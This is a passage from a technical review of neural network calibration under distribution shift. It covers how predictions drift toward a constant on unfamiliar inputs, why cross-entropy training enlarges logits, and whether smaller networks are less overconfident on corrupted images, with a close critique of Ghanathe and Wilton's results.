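They measured the size of each image shift by training a linear classifier to tell the shifted images from the training images, using features from a separate pretrained network. The average probability of "shifted" that it assigns to the shifted images is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and 1 when it separates them perfectly. For classification networks, they measured the distance between a prediction p and the constant prediction c by KL(p ‖ c). When the classes are balanced, this equals log K − H(p), where K is the number of classes and H(p) is the entropy of p, so a shorter distance means higher entropy.

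The predictions came closer to the constant as the shift grew. This held for images and text, convolutional networks and transformers, and three loss functions. The Amazon result deserves less weight than the rest because the team amplified the shift by keeping only reviews that the network had misclassified. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, so that selection alone could bring the average closer to the constant. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of shift also has a weakness. A test set of only one familiar kind of picture is easy to tell from the full training set, so it scores as a large shift even if the network handles it well.

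In the proposed mechanism, the signal from an unfamiliar picture weakens at each layer. A layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds a bias. After training, a few directions account for most of the matrix's effect, and the features of training pictures lie mostly along those directions. The features of an unfamiliar picture lie partly outside them, so the multiplication preserves less of the signal. Near the output, the signal may be so weak that the biases largely determine the prediction.

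Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As rotation or noise increased, the features in the later layers became shorter relative to those of training images, and less of each one lay along the main directions of the weights. When the team set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining layers produced, from their biases alone, an output close to the optimal constant prediction. Feature lengths followed the same trend in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

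For a classifier with balanced classes, a simpler explanation would fit equally well, because shrinking all the logits towards zero also flattens the probabilities. The two explanations imply different results for some of the other networks, which predict a mean and a variance instead of class probabilities. The best constant prediction for these networks has a large variance. Their predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar, which a general shrinking of outputs would not explain.

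A network can therefore default to a cautious decision if its constant prediction favors one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a network whose predictions have fully reverted to the constant will abstain. These networks abstained more often as the shift increased. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained and received much less reward on strongly shifted data.

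Several later papers also describe short feature vectors on unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a classifier with only two features in its last layer, so each input could be plotted as a point. OOD inputs gathered near the origin rather than along the boundaries between classes. *DAVIS* (2026) bases a detection method on the premise that activations are larger on familiar inputs. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives a theory for networks trained with weight decay for long enough that the features of each class shrink to a tight cluster. In that limit, the average feature vector of an unfamiliar class moves to the origin, and the average output over the class is maximally uncertain.

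That last result is about average outputs, which can have high entropy even when every individual prediction has low entropy. The same is true of the distribution of a network's answers over a whole test set.

A related proof applies to tabular foundation models, which take a whole table of labelled examples as input and predict the missing labels. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), all queries far enough from the table get the same prediction. Accuracy on those queries is then the share that belong to the predicted class. The proof describes the limit of a trend, not an experimental result.

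### Where the drift fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions, the first of which is adversarial inputs, pictures with small changes calculated to cause errors. On adversarial MNIST digits, a classifier's feature vectors were longer than on the originals in every layer, and its predictions moved away from the constant prediction. The changes may align the features with the network's weights, the opposite of what happens under ordinary shifts.

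The second exception involves a corruption from the standard benchmarks. When a network estimated age from portraits, its predictions drifted towards the constant as blur increased. As impulse noise increased, they drifted away from it, and the network's feature vectors became longer. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, which fits the higher ages it predicted for noisier faces. If they are right, a corruption that resembles a pattern the network has learned to detect can strengthen the signal, while one that removes detail weakens it. The same corruption might raise entropy on one task and lower it on another.

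Feature length also depends on training. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares feature lengths in four vision transformers with the same architecture and describes cases that violate the basic assumption of detection methods based on length. Short features can also hide unfamiliar inputs from the Mahalanobis method, which flags inputs whose features lie far from the clusters of the known classes. When the researchers halved the feature lengths of OOD pictures, the method accepted all of them as familiar. But shortening the same features would tend to raise the entropy of the softmax, which would help a detector that uses an entropy threshold.

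### How both accounts can hold

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α also multiplies the logits by α. The output therefore depends on the input's length and direction. Hein and colleagues increase the length and keep the direction fixed. In image experiments like those of Kang and colleagues, the shifts mainly change the direction. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis also assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1.

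One picture can illustrate both results. Suppose heavy fog leaves the top logit of a ten-class network only 1 ahead of the others, which gives a confidence of 0.23. If the pixel values could grow twentyfold, the lead would be 20 and the confidence would exceed 0.9999999. Pixel values cannot grow that much, so on real pictures an observer would see the drop in confidence.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently. They say that outputs grow without bound only in regression networks without normalisation, and they give three reasons why other networks drift to a constant: softmax outputs cannot exceed 1, normalisation layers limit activations, and distant inputs in high dimensions produce weak features. The first reason does not resolve the conflict, because Hein and colleagues proved their theorem for softmax classifiers, and confidence can tend to 1 without exceeding it. Normalisation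 cannot be essential, since Kang and colleagues found the shorter features without it. The bounded range of the inputs and the weaker features seem to explain most of the difference between the results.

### Why entropy and overconfidence can rise together

A network becomes less confident as its output drifts towards a constant, but it may still be overconfident, because accuracy can fall faster than confidence. The figures below are invented, and the entropies assume ten classes, with the probability not given to the top class spread evenly over the other nine.

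| Condition | Accuracy | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Medium severity | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| High severity | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.27 | 0.30 |

Someone who plotted only the entropies would see a network that responds well to corruption. Its overconfidence has nevertheless grown from 0.01 to 0.30.

Real networks seem to follow this pattern. Kang and colleagues found that a ResNet-20's predictions moved towards the constant on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Ovadia and colleagues trained similar networks, whose calibration error grew as the corruption became more severe.

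One reason confidence can lag behind is that the softmax hardly reacts when the top logit is far ahead. Pearce and colleagues express this with a simplified formula. They write z for the features in the last layer and θ for the angle between z and the weights of the nearest class. If the weights of the classes are evenly spaced and of unit length, and z is equally far in angle from all the other classes, then

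confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

The length ‖z‖ represents how strongly the features of known classes are present, and cos θ how familiar their combination is. Halving the length has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling the temperature. For ten classes the formula gives these values:

| Feature length | cos θ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
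| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Corruption that halves the length of the feature vector lowers confidence only from 0.9996 to 0.95. Accuracy may drop much further, because even a small rotation of the vector can give the wrong class the highest score. Networks trained for a long time often have longer feature vectors, which corruption must shorten more before confidence drops noticeably.

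Theory does not settle whether large networks lose confidence more readily than small ones on unfamiliar inputs. In the idealised networks that Kang and colleagues analyse, greater depth and width bring the number of directions along which signals can pass through each layer closer to one, so unfamiliar features should shrink more easily in large networks. Pearce and colleagues also found in experiments that depth strengthens the filtering of unfamiliar inputs. But a large network may also begin with a bigger logit lead, which would help keep its confidence high.

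### Unlike inputs with the same features

An unfamiliar input may also produce features that are neither short nor unusual. A classifier discards most of the information in a picture, so two very different pictures can have the same features in the last layer, and therefore the same logits and entropy. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a network that confused ankle boots with digits. Corruption could have the same effect. If blur closes the gap at the top of a 4, the blurred digit may have the same features as a clean 9, and no entropy threshold could then separate the two.

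Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They scored every input by its predictive entropy and by how rare its last-layer features were under a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training data's features. An OOD input detected by the second score but not by entropy had unusual features but a confident softmax output. They attributed the OOD inputs that the second score missed to overlap between their features and those of the training data.

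| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, rarity of features | Loss from confident softmax (points) | Loss from overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

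The published table gives 0.7 for the overlap on CIFAR-10, but an AUROC of 89.3% is 10.7 points short of 100%, and only 10.7 agrees with the published mean. On average, overlap lowered AUROC more than confident predictions on unusual features did, although the reverse was true for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The column for confident predictions also includes the effect of ambiguous clean pictures. The overlap figures are probably somewhat too high, since any flaw in the fitted clusters counts as overlap.

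Pearce and colleagues found almost no overlap in an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. That comparison used a different architecture and easier tasks, such as telling pets from satellite images, so it does not isolate the effect of pretraining. They also warn that their results do not concern calibration, and they tested only unrelated datasets. Their figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a corrupted picture takes on the features of another class.

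Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more fundamental argument that a classifier learns features that separate its own classes and isn't trained to learn any that would reveal an unknown one. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. The model didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from trucks, and its features for the two animals largely overlapped. A detector based on distance from the training classes' feature clusters reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

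Li and colleagues found the same problem in larger networks. They took two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both the known and the OOD pictures. This gave the classifier an advantage over an ordinary detector, which never sees the OOD pictures in advance, but it still could not separate the harder sets cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

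Some apparent overlap comes from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a test in which the supposedly unknown inputs included a class from the network's training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Training also affects how much the features of known and unknown inputs overlap. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, averaging results over 21 detection methods. As accuracy on ordinary pictures increased, detection of OOD inputs first improved and then got worse. Some training recipes blend pictures or paste part of one into another. Such strong regularisation compressed the features and increased the overlap between known and unknown inputs. All 56 networks had the same architecture, so differences in size cannot explain the result.

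## How training and capacity push confidence up

Corruption lowers a network's confidence only slightly if the top logit is much larger than the others on the clean input, and training largely determines the size of that gap. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood (NLL). This loss keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

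### Why the logits keep growing

With two classes, the loss on one picture depends only on its margin m, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

When the network is right with a margin of 2, its confidence is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Tripling the weights and biases of the last layer triples all the logits, which raises the margin to 6 and the confidence to 0.998, and cuts the loss to 0.0025. No prediction changes, and the network learns nothing new about the pictures.

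No finite margin brings the loss to zero, so the gradient shrinks but never vanishes, falling from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to 0.0025 at a margin of 6. If a network trained on a single picture with a fixed step size, its margin would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further increase of 2.3 would take about ten times as many steps as the last. Real networks therefore end training with large but finite logits, and longer training tends to make them larger.

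*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) restates the exact result for logistic regression, which is in effect a one-layer network with two classes. If a linear boundary can separate the classes in the training data, gradient descent lengthens the weight vector without limit, while the vector's direction converges to the one that gives the widest margin. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cites a similar result for deeper networks, but adds that growing margins do not by themselves imply worse calibration. If accuracy on new images rises as fast as confidence, the gap between them does not widen.

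The gap comes from the pictures that the network gets wrong. Tripling the last layer triples the logits of every input, and on a misclassified one the wrong class is ahead, so its lead triples too. Suppose every training picture has a margin of 2. On the test set, 90% of pictures also have a margin of 2, while on the other 10% the wrong class leads by 1. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Original logits | Tripled logits |
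|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.0025 |
| Test accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence on misclassified test pictures | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Average test confidence | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Test loss | 0.246 | 0.307 |

Only the first row affects training. If fog then lowered accuracy to 0.60 without changing the size of the leads, the network with tripled logits would have an average confidence of 0.98.

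Real training doesn't only rescale a network's outputs; it also moves the boundaries between classes. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) shows that once a network classifies all its training pictures correctly, its calibration error on them lies between 1/K and K − 1 times the average of exp(−m). Here K is the number of classes and m is the margin, now defined as the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. As the margins grow, this error falls to zero. On misclassified test pictures, nothing pushes the true class ahead, and the wrong class's lead can grow. The gap between training and test calibration error was widest with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of the gradient's components. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, Muon brought the training ECE close to zero while the test ECE stayed high.

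A more direct test is to block the rescaling and see whether overconfidence falls. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) did roughly this with OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights and would only lengthen them. A network trained this way on 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels matched the accuracy of one trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with lower test loss, less overconfidence and higher predictive entropy. The advantage persisted on CIFAR-10-C and under longer training. The experiment used one dataset with few labels, but it links weight growth to overconfidence on corrupted images, which most work on this mechanism hasn't tested.

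### The experiments of 2017

The belief that large networks are overconfident owes much to Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 compared older and newer architectures on clean test pictures. Their expected calibration errors, before any correction, included these:

| Network | Layers | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| DenseNet | 40 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 4.5% | 15.0% |
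| ResNet | 110 | 4.6% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the older LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. This gap in calibration was much smaller on CIFAR-10. A 152-layer ResNet trained on images of house numbers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44% and an error rate of about 2%, so great depth does little harm to calibration when the network makes few errors.

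These networks differ in more than size. In more controlled experiments on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues varied the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, then the number of filters per layer in a 14-layer ResNet. ECE grew substantially in both cases, though even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. They also added batch normalisation, which standardises activations within each training batch, to a six-layer convolutional network. This improved accuracy slightly but worsened calibration, whatever the learning rate. Finally, they varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer ResNet. Calibration kept improving as the penalty grew, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

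Their strongest evidence for the mechanism is a training curve. A 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 improved sharply in both test error and test NLL when the learning rate dropped at epoch 250. The test NLL then rose as the network overfitted, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network classified more images correctly even as its probabilities got worse, much as in the invented table, where rescaling raises the test loss without changing accuracy. Choosing the final network by accuracy would therefore have meant choosing an overconfident one.

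Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Their result also does not hold for all newer networks. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that many were well calibrated, and some recent ones are underconfident.

### The capacity argument

Guo and colleagues suggest that extra capacity lowers the training loss further and so makes a network more confident on average. Written out, the argument for small networks needs four premises:

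1. A large network can classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and a small enough one cannot.
2. After that point, further training lowers the loss mainly by enlarging the logits.
3. The larger logits carry over to test inputs, including misclassified ones.
4. The errors that remain in a small network's training set hold its logits down.

The fourth premise follows from the loss. If the test set of the invented example were instead the training set of a small network that gets 10% of its examples wrong and cannot do better, tripling the logits would raise the training loss from 0.246 to 0.307. The loss is lowest, at about 0.214, when the logits are multiplied by about 1.5, so training would stop scaling them there. Average confidence would then be 0.94, still above the accuracy of 0.90 but well below the 0.99 that a network without training errors could reach.

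Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested much of this. They trained a vision transformer to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Early on, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test pictures, although the test error was still above 20%. Once the network began to fit its training set closely, its training ECE went to zero and its test ECE climbed until it nearly equalled the test error, as happens when a network is almost certain of every prediction. When every epoch used new pictures, the test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

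Across several architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets and MLP-Mixers, the gap between test and training ECE never exceeded the gap between test and training error. Carrell and colleagues conclude that anything that narrows the gap in error, including using a smaller network, should also improve calibration.

This supports the second and third premises well, but the first and fourth only indirectly, because the "underparametrised" networks in the main comparison were the same size as the others and had more data. The experiment shows that fitting a fixed training set leads to overconfidence, but not how small a network must be to avoid it. That size surely depends on the task. Even a four-layer network can probably fit nearly all of MNIST, so the argument gives no reason to expect the digit classifier of Ghanathe and Wilton to avoid overconfidence. Its median confidence on fog was 0.99.

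This reasoning applies to corrupted inputs only if the lower confidence that small networks learn on clean pictures persists under corruption. Carrell and colleagues' bound does little to support that assumption. A small network may have nearly equal error on training pictures and clean test pictures, but fog can raise its error far above both, and the bound then permits a large calibration error.

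### Overconfidence with few parameters

A model can be overconfident without spare capacity. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for logistic regression with many more examples, n, than parameters, d. A logistic model generates the labels, so the fitted model has the right form. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and training without regularisation, and lets n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. At every confidence above 0.5, the model's accuracy is lower than its confidence, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

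The cause is estimation error. Let w be the true weight vector, ŵ the fitted one and θ the angle between them. When the model predicts a probability p, the true frequency is

E[ σ( (‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w‖ · sin θ · Z ) ]

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability, and Z is a standard normal variable. Suppose that w has length 1, ŵ is 5% too long and cos θ is 0.95. A prediction of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20, but the first term brings it down to 1.99, a probability of 0.880. The second term has a mean of zero. It still lowers the result, because the logistic function flattens towards 1 and an upward error adds less than an equal downward error takes away. The true frequency comes out at about 0.876.

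In simulations with 100 parameters, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size from 400 to 10,000, though it shrank as the sample grew. They also fitted a logistic model to five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, and found it overconfident on the real labels. They constructed an underconfident case, but it required an unusual replacement for the logistic function and covered only confidences between 0.50 and 0.51.

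The theorem shows that excess parameters are not the only source of overconfidence. It is still consistent with the argument that greater capacity increases overconfidence, because an error proportional to d/n grows with the number of parameters d when the amount of data n is fixed.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) dispute that part in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. In plain logistic regression, the number of parameters equals the number of input features, so varying d/n cannot show which of the two causes the overconfidence. Clarté and colleagues separate the two with a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Widening this layer adds trained parameters to the second layer without changing the inputs.

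Without effective regularisation, overconfidence peaked near the point where the network was barely wide enough to fit its training set. At the peak, predictions with a confidence of 0.75 were right only about half the time. Beyond it, calibration improved as the network grew wider. Temperature scaling removed the peak, but tuning the regularisation for accuracy did not.

If real networks behave this way, the smaller of two networks is better calibrated when both are smaller than the size at the peak, and the larger is better calibrated when both are past it. However, the model differs greatly from an image classifier because its inputs are Gaussian and its first layer never learns features, while learning features is most of what a deep network does.

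### Interrupting the growth

Whether the logits reach extreme values also depends on choices that leave the number of parameters unchanged. Label smoothing alters the target. Instead of 1 and 0, a two-class network might train towards 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.05m

Increasing the margin from 2 to 6 now raises the loss from 0.227 to 0.302. The loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94, where the confidence is 0.95. But this target is the same for every picture, however hard, so a network that was 95% confident on foggy pictures and got 60% of them right would still be badly overconfident.

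Weight decay limits confidence by keeping the weights small. If the margin is a single weight w and the penalty is 0.005w², the total loss is lowest at a margin of 3.4, with a confidence of 0.97. A penalty one tenth as strong lets the margin reach 5.2 and the confidence 0.995. *LiST* (2026) limits the logits more directly, by capping how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. A very tight cap forces the probabilities towards uniform and makes the network underconfident, while a loose one has no effect on the usual overconfidence. On the datasets tested, calibration error had a single clear minimum between these extremes.

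Early stopping limits the growth. Wu and colleagues study logistic regression with more parameters than examples and noisy labels. They show that the model becomes calibrated as the data increase if training stops at the right time, but keeps a constant calibration error if training runs to convergence. The right time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem proves that a good stopping point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Early stopping also resembles weight decay. For any smooth convex loss, the weights along the two paths differ in length by at most a factor of about 3.4 and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

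Practitioners usually stop training when the loss on held-out images is lowest. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split that loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how well the network separates the classes regardless of its confidence. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, so the usual rule stopped training at an epoch that was best for neither. They recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and then correcting calibration by temperature scaling, which lowered test loss across several architectures and kinds of data. This approach is riskier for corrupted inputs because the temperature is fitted on clean images.

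None of these remedies is dependable. *h-calibration* (2025) lists label smoothing, weight decay and early stopping among many training methods that lack a proven link to calibration error, and cites a dozen negative reports on such methods. These remedies and the choice of optimiser can still make a considerable difference at a fixed model size. Morosini and colleagues trained the same ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with each of four optimisers, using plain cross-entropy and then CalMO, a loss that favours margins that hold up under small changes to the image.

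| Optimiser | Accuracy, cross-entropy | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.020 | 0.017 |

With plain cross-entropy, the ECE under SGD was four times that under SAM, which looks for weights around which the loss changes little. Part of that difference may reflect accuracy, because a network that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to be confidently wrong. The Muon results separate calibration from accuracy better, because CalMO cut Muon's ECE by more than two thirds while accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. This was measured on clean test images, with no change in the number of parameters.

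## The case that smaller networks are less overconfident on corrupted inputs

A network too small to fit all its training pictures cannot keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits, so it should be less certain than a large one on a fogged picture. Ghanathe and Wilton's results seem to confirm this. They design classifiers for microcontrollers, some of which have only 256 KB for the whole program, and they found that the smaller ResNets they trained were less overconfident on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. They conclude that "model overconfidence decreases with its size". They based their method on this finding. It copies weights from early exits, which are classifiers attached partway through a network, into extra output layers at the network's end.

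Hardware limits such devices to a small network, which is less accurate, but if the finding is general, that network would give a better warning when the lens frosts over.

### Four sizes of one network

Ghanathe and Wilton compared ResNets with one to four stacks (groups of layers with shortcut connections around them) on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Stacks | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted Brier score | Corrupted NLL |
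|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.034 | 0.204 | 0.280 | 0.099 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.032 | 0.207 | 0.252 | 0.097 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.037 | 0.27 | 0.253 | 0.095 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.056 | 0.25 | 0.426 | 0.109 | 3.68 |

The case for small networks depends on the last row. The four-stack network was the most accurate on clean pictures but the worst calibrated on corrupted ones, where its ECE was 50% higher than the one-stack network's. Its accuracy on corrupted pictures was close to the three-stack network's, so the difference in calibration between those two comes almost entirely from confidence. The four-stack network also had the worst Brier score and NLL. That agreement matters because Ghanathe and Wilton distrust ECE and give it little weight in their main results.

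The other three rows, for networks with one, two and three stacks, show no such trend. The smallest of these networks had the worst ECE, Brier score and NLL on corrupted pictures, as well as the lowest accuracy. The table therefore shows a jump at the fourth stack rather than a steady rise with size. Someone who wanted good calibration under corruption would choose two or three stacks. On clean pictures, the three-stack network is 2 points less accurate than the largest network, and the one-stack network is 17 points less accurate.

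The table gives one figure per size and no spread over training runs. The gap between 0.252 and 0.253 means nothing, and even the gap between 0.253 and 0.280 might disappear if the networks were retrained. Chance alone can change a single network's confidence on unfamiliar pictures, as the disagreement within deep ensembles shows. The jump of 0.17 at the fourth stack is probably too large to be due to chance, but it depends on one network.

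"Less overconfident" is also relative here. The reported Brier scores seem to be divided by the ten classes. On that scale, a network that ignored the picture and gave every class a probability of 0.1 would score 0.09, better than any of the four networks. Ghanathe and Wilton's formula for NLL adds a term for each wrong class, and under it the same uniform prediction would score 3.25. The three smaller networks did very slightly better than that, and the largest did clearly worse.

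A network with only a few thousand parameters can also be confidently wrong on corrupted inputs. The four-layer digit classifier in the same paper has 3,900 parameters, and its NLL rose from 0.29 on clean digits to an average of 5.2 across the MNIST-C corruptions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is usually close to accuracy when the classes are balanced, fell from 0.91 to 0.53. The standard deviation of the NLL was 8.4, so a few corruptions probably account for much of the average. The plain CIFAR-10 network, with 78,600 parameters, had an average NLL of 1.9 on corrupted pictures, but the two tasks differ too much for these results to show the effect of size.

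### How much of the difference was there from the start

A large network may be more confident on corrupted pictures simply because it is more confident on all pictures. The published figures allow a rough check. Because ECE ignores the sign of the gap in each bin, it cannot be smaller than the overall gap:

|mean confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE

Mean confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when no bin is underconfident. That is very likely on corrupted pictures with an accuracy of 0.20 to 0.27. It is plausible but less certain on clean ones. If it holds for both, the four networks behaved like this (differences computed before rounding):

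| Stacks | Clean confidence | Corrupted confidence | Fall in confidence | Fall in accuracy | Confidence lost per point of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

The smallest and the largest network both lost 0.27 in confidence. The largest started 0.19 higher and ended 0.19 higher, so the starting level explains the whole difference between them. The networks with three and four stacks started only 0.04 apart but ended 0.15 apart, which the starting level can't explain, so the fourth stack did more than raise confidence by the same amount on all inputs.

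The estimates for clean images could be wrong. If every bin was underconfident on those images, the one-stack network would have started at 0.69 and the four-stack network at 0.83, and their falls would shrink to 0.20 and 0.16. The two middle networks would still fall the most.

This pattern supports the capacity argument fairly well, since a network that cannot fit its training set should be less confident even on clean inputs. It gives less support to the idea that a small network's confidence drops more when inputs are corrupted. Only a larger drop would help an alarm that compares a network's confidence with its own level on clean inputs.

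Which method shows the larger fall in confidence also depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, median confidence fell by 0.075 under Monte Carlo dropout and by 0.12 (from 0.69 to 0.57) under Ghanathe and Wilton's own method. As a share of the clean value, it fell more under dropout (22% against 17%). Ghanathe and Wilton attribute the small drop under dropout to the excess parameters of modern networks. But the number of parameters can't explain why the two methods differ, because both ran on the same MobileNetV2 of 2.5 million parameters, to which their method adds only about 3%.

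One simple control would be to fit a temperature for each of the four ResNets on clean images before testing them on corrupted ones. The four-stack network had the highest clean ECE, so its ECE would probably fall the most. If the jump disappeared, the fourth stack had mainly enlarged the logits. A second control would be to stop training each network at the same training loss, which would show how much of the jump comes from continued training after a network has fitted its training set. Ghanathe and Wilton trained their standard three-stack ResNet for 200 epochs. If all four sizes had the same schedule, the largest probably fitted its training set first, and its logits then kept growing for the most epochs.

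### Which corruptions lie behind the table

The four networks' accuracies on corrupted inputs are strangely low, at 0.20 to 0.27, when random guessing would give 0.10. Elsewhere in the paper, the plain three-stack ResNet has an F1 score of 0.60 averaged over all of CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and an ensemble of early exits built on the same network has 0.64.

The three-stack ResNet in the size comparison had an accuracy of only 0.27 under corruption. A weaker network doesn't explain this, because its clean accuracy was 0.87, slightly above the standard ResNet's 0.83. The table of four sizes doesn't list the corruptions used. Judging from the accuracies, the images were probably a harsh selection, perhaps severity 5 alone or a few of the most damaging kinds of corruption.

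If it is right, the table covers only severe corruptions, where a network can do no better than move towards equal probabilities. Ghanathe and Wilton note that most corruptions at severities 1 and 2 are too weak to cause a drop in accuracy that their monitor would count. A size effect seen under severe corruption might be absent or reversed under mild corruption.

### Fog and noise

Ghanathe and Wilton break the results down by kind of corruption, which is more informative than the pooled figures. They report how much average confidence fell from clean images to images with fog and to images with Gaussian noise. A negative number means confidence rose.

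| Stacks | Fall under fog | Fall under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% |
| 2 | 24% | −1.2% |
| 3 | 18% | 12% |
| 4 | 11% | 13% |

Fog provides the best evidence for this view. The drop in confidence shrinks with every added stack, and the smallest network loses almost three times as large a share of its confidence as the largest. If the percentages are shares of the clean confidences estimated above, average confidence on fogged pictures is about 0.53, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.84, from the smallest network to the largest. The smallest and largest are therefore 0.31 apart on fog, compared with 0.19 on clean pictures. The largest network's higher starting confidence accounts for that 0.19, and the remaining 0.12 is a real difference in sensitivity to corruption.

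Gaussian noise gives nearly the opposite order. The two larger networks lost the most confidence, and the two-stack network became slightly more confident on noisy images than on clean ones. By the same estimate, average confidence on noise is 0.70, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.82, so three of the four networks are almost equal. The analysis by Kang and colleagues suggested that unfamiliar features should fade more easily in large networks, which fits the noise results but not the fog results.

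Both sets of falls are much smaller than those in the pooled comparison, where confidence fell by at least 19% for the four-stack network and at least 39% for the two-stack network, even on the least favourable assumption about clean confidence. The fog and Gaussian noise results here can't be typical of the pooled pictures, so other corruptions, or higher severities, must have lowered confidence far more.

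A smaller fall in confidence isn't always a fault, either. Suppose the one-stack network classifies 40% of fogged pictures correctly and the four-stack network 80% (both accuracies are invented). With average confidences of 0.53 and 0.84, the small network would be overconfident by 0.13 and the large one by 0.04. The large network would then be better calibrated, even though its confidence fell less. Listing each size's accuracy on fog beside its fall in confidence would show whether the larger falls in small networks reflect better calibration or just lower accuracy.

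Of the benchmark's 19 corruptions, one supports the view and one contradicts it. A small network might well give the clearer warning with an outdoor camera, where fog is the main problem, but there is no reason in these figures to expect the same with a cheap sensor in poor light, where the usual problem is noise.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

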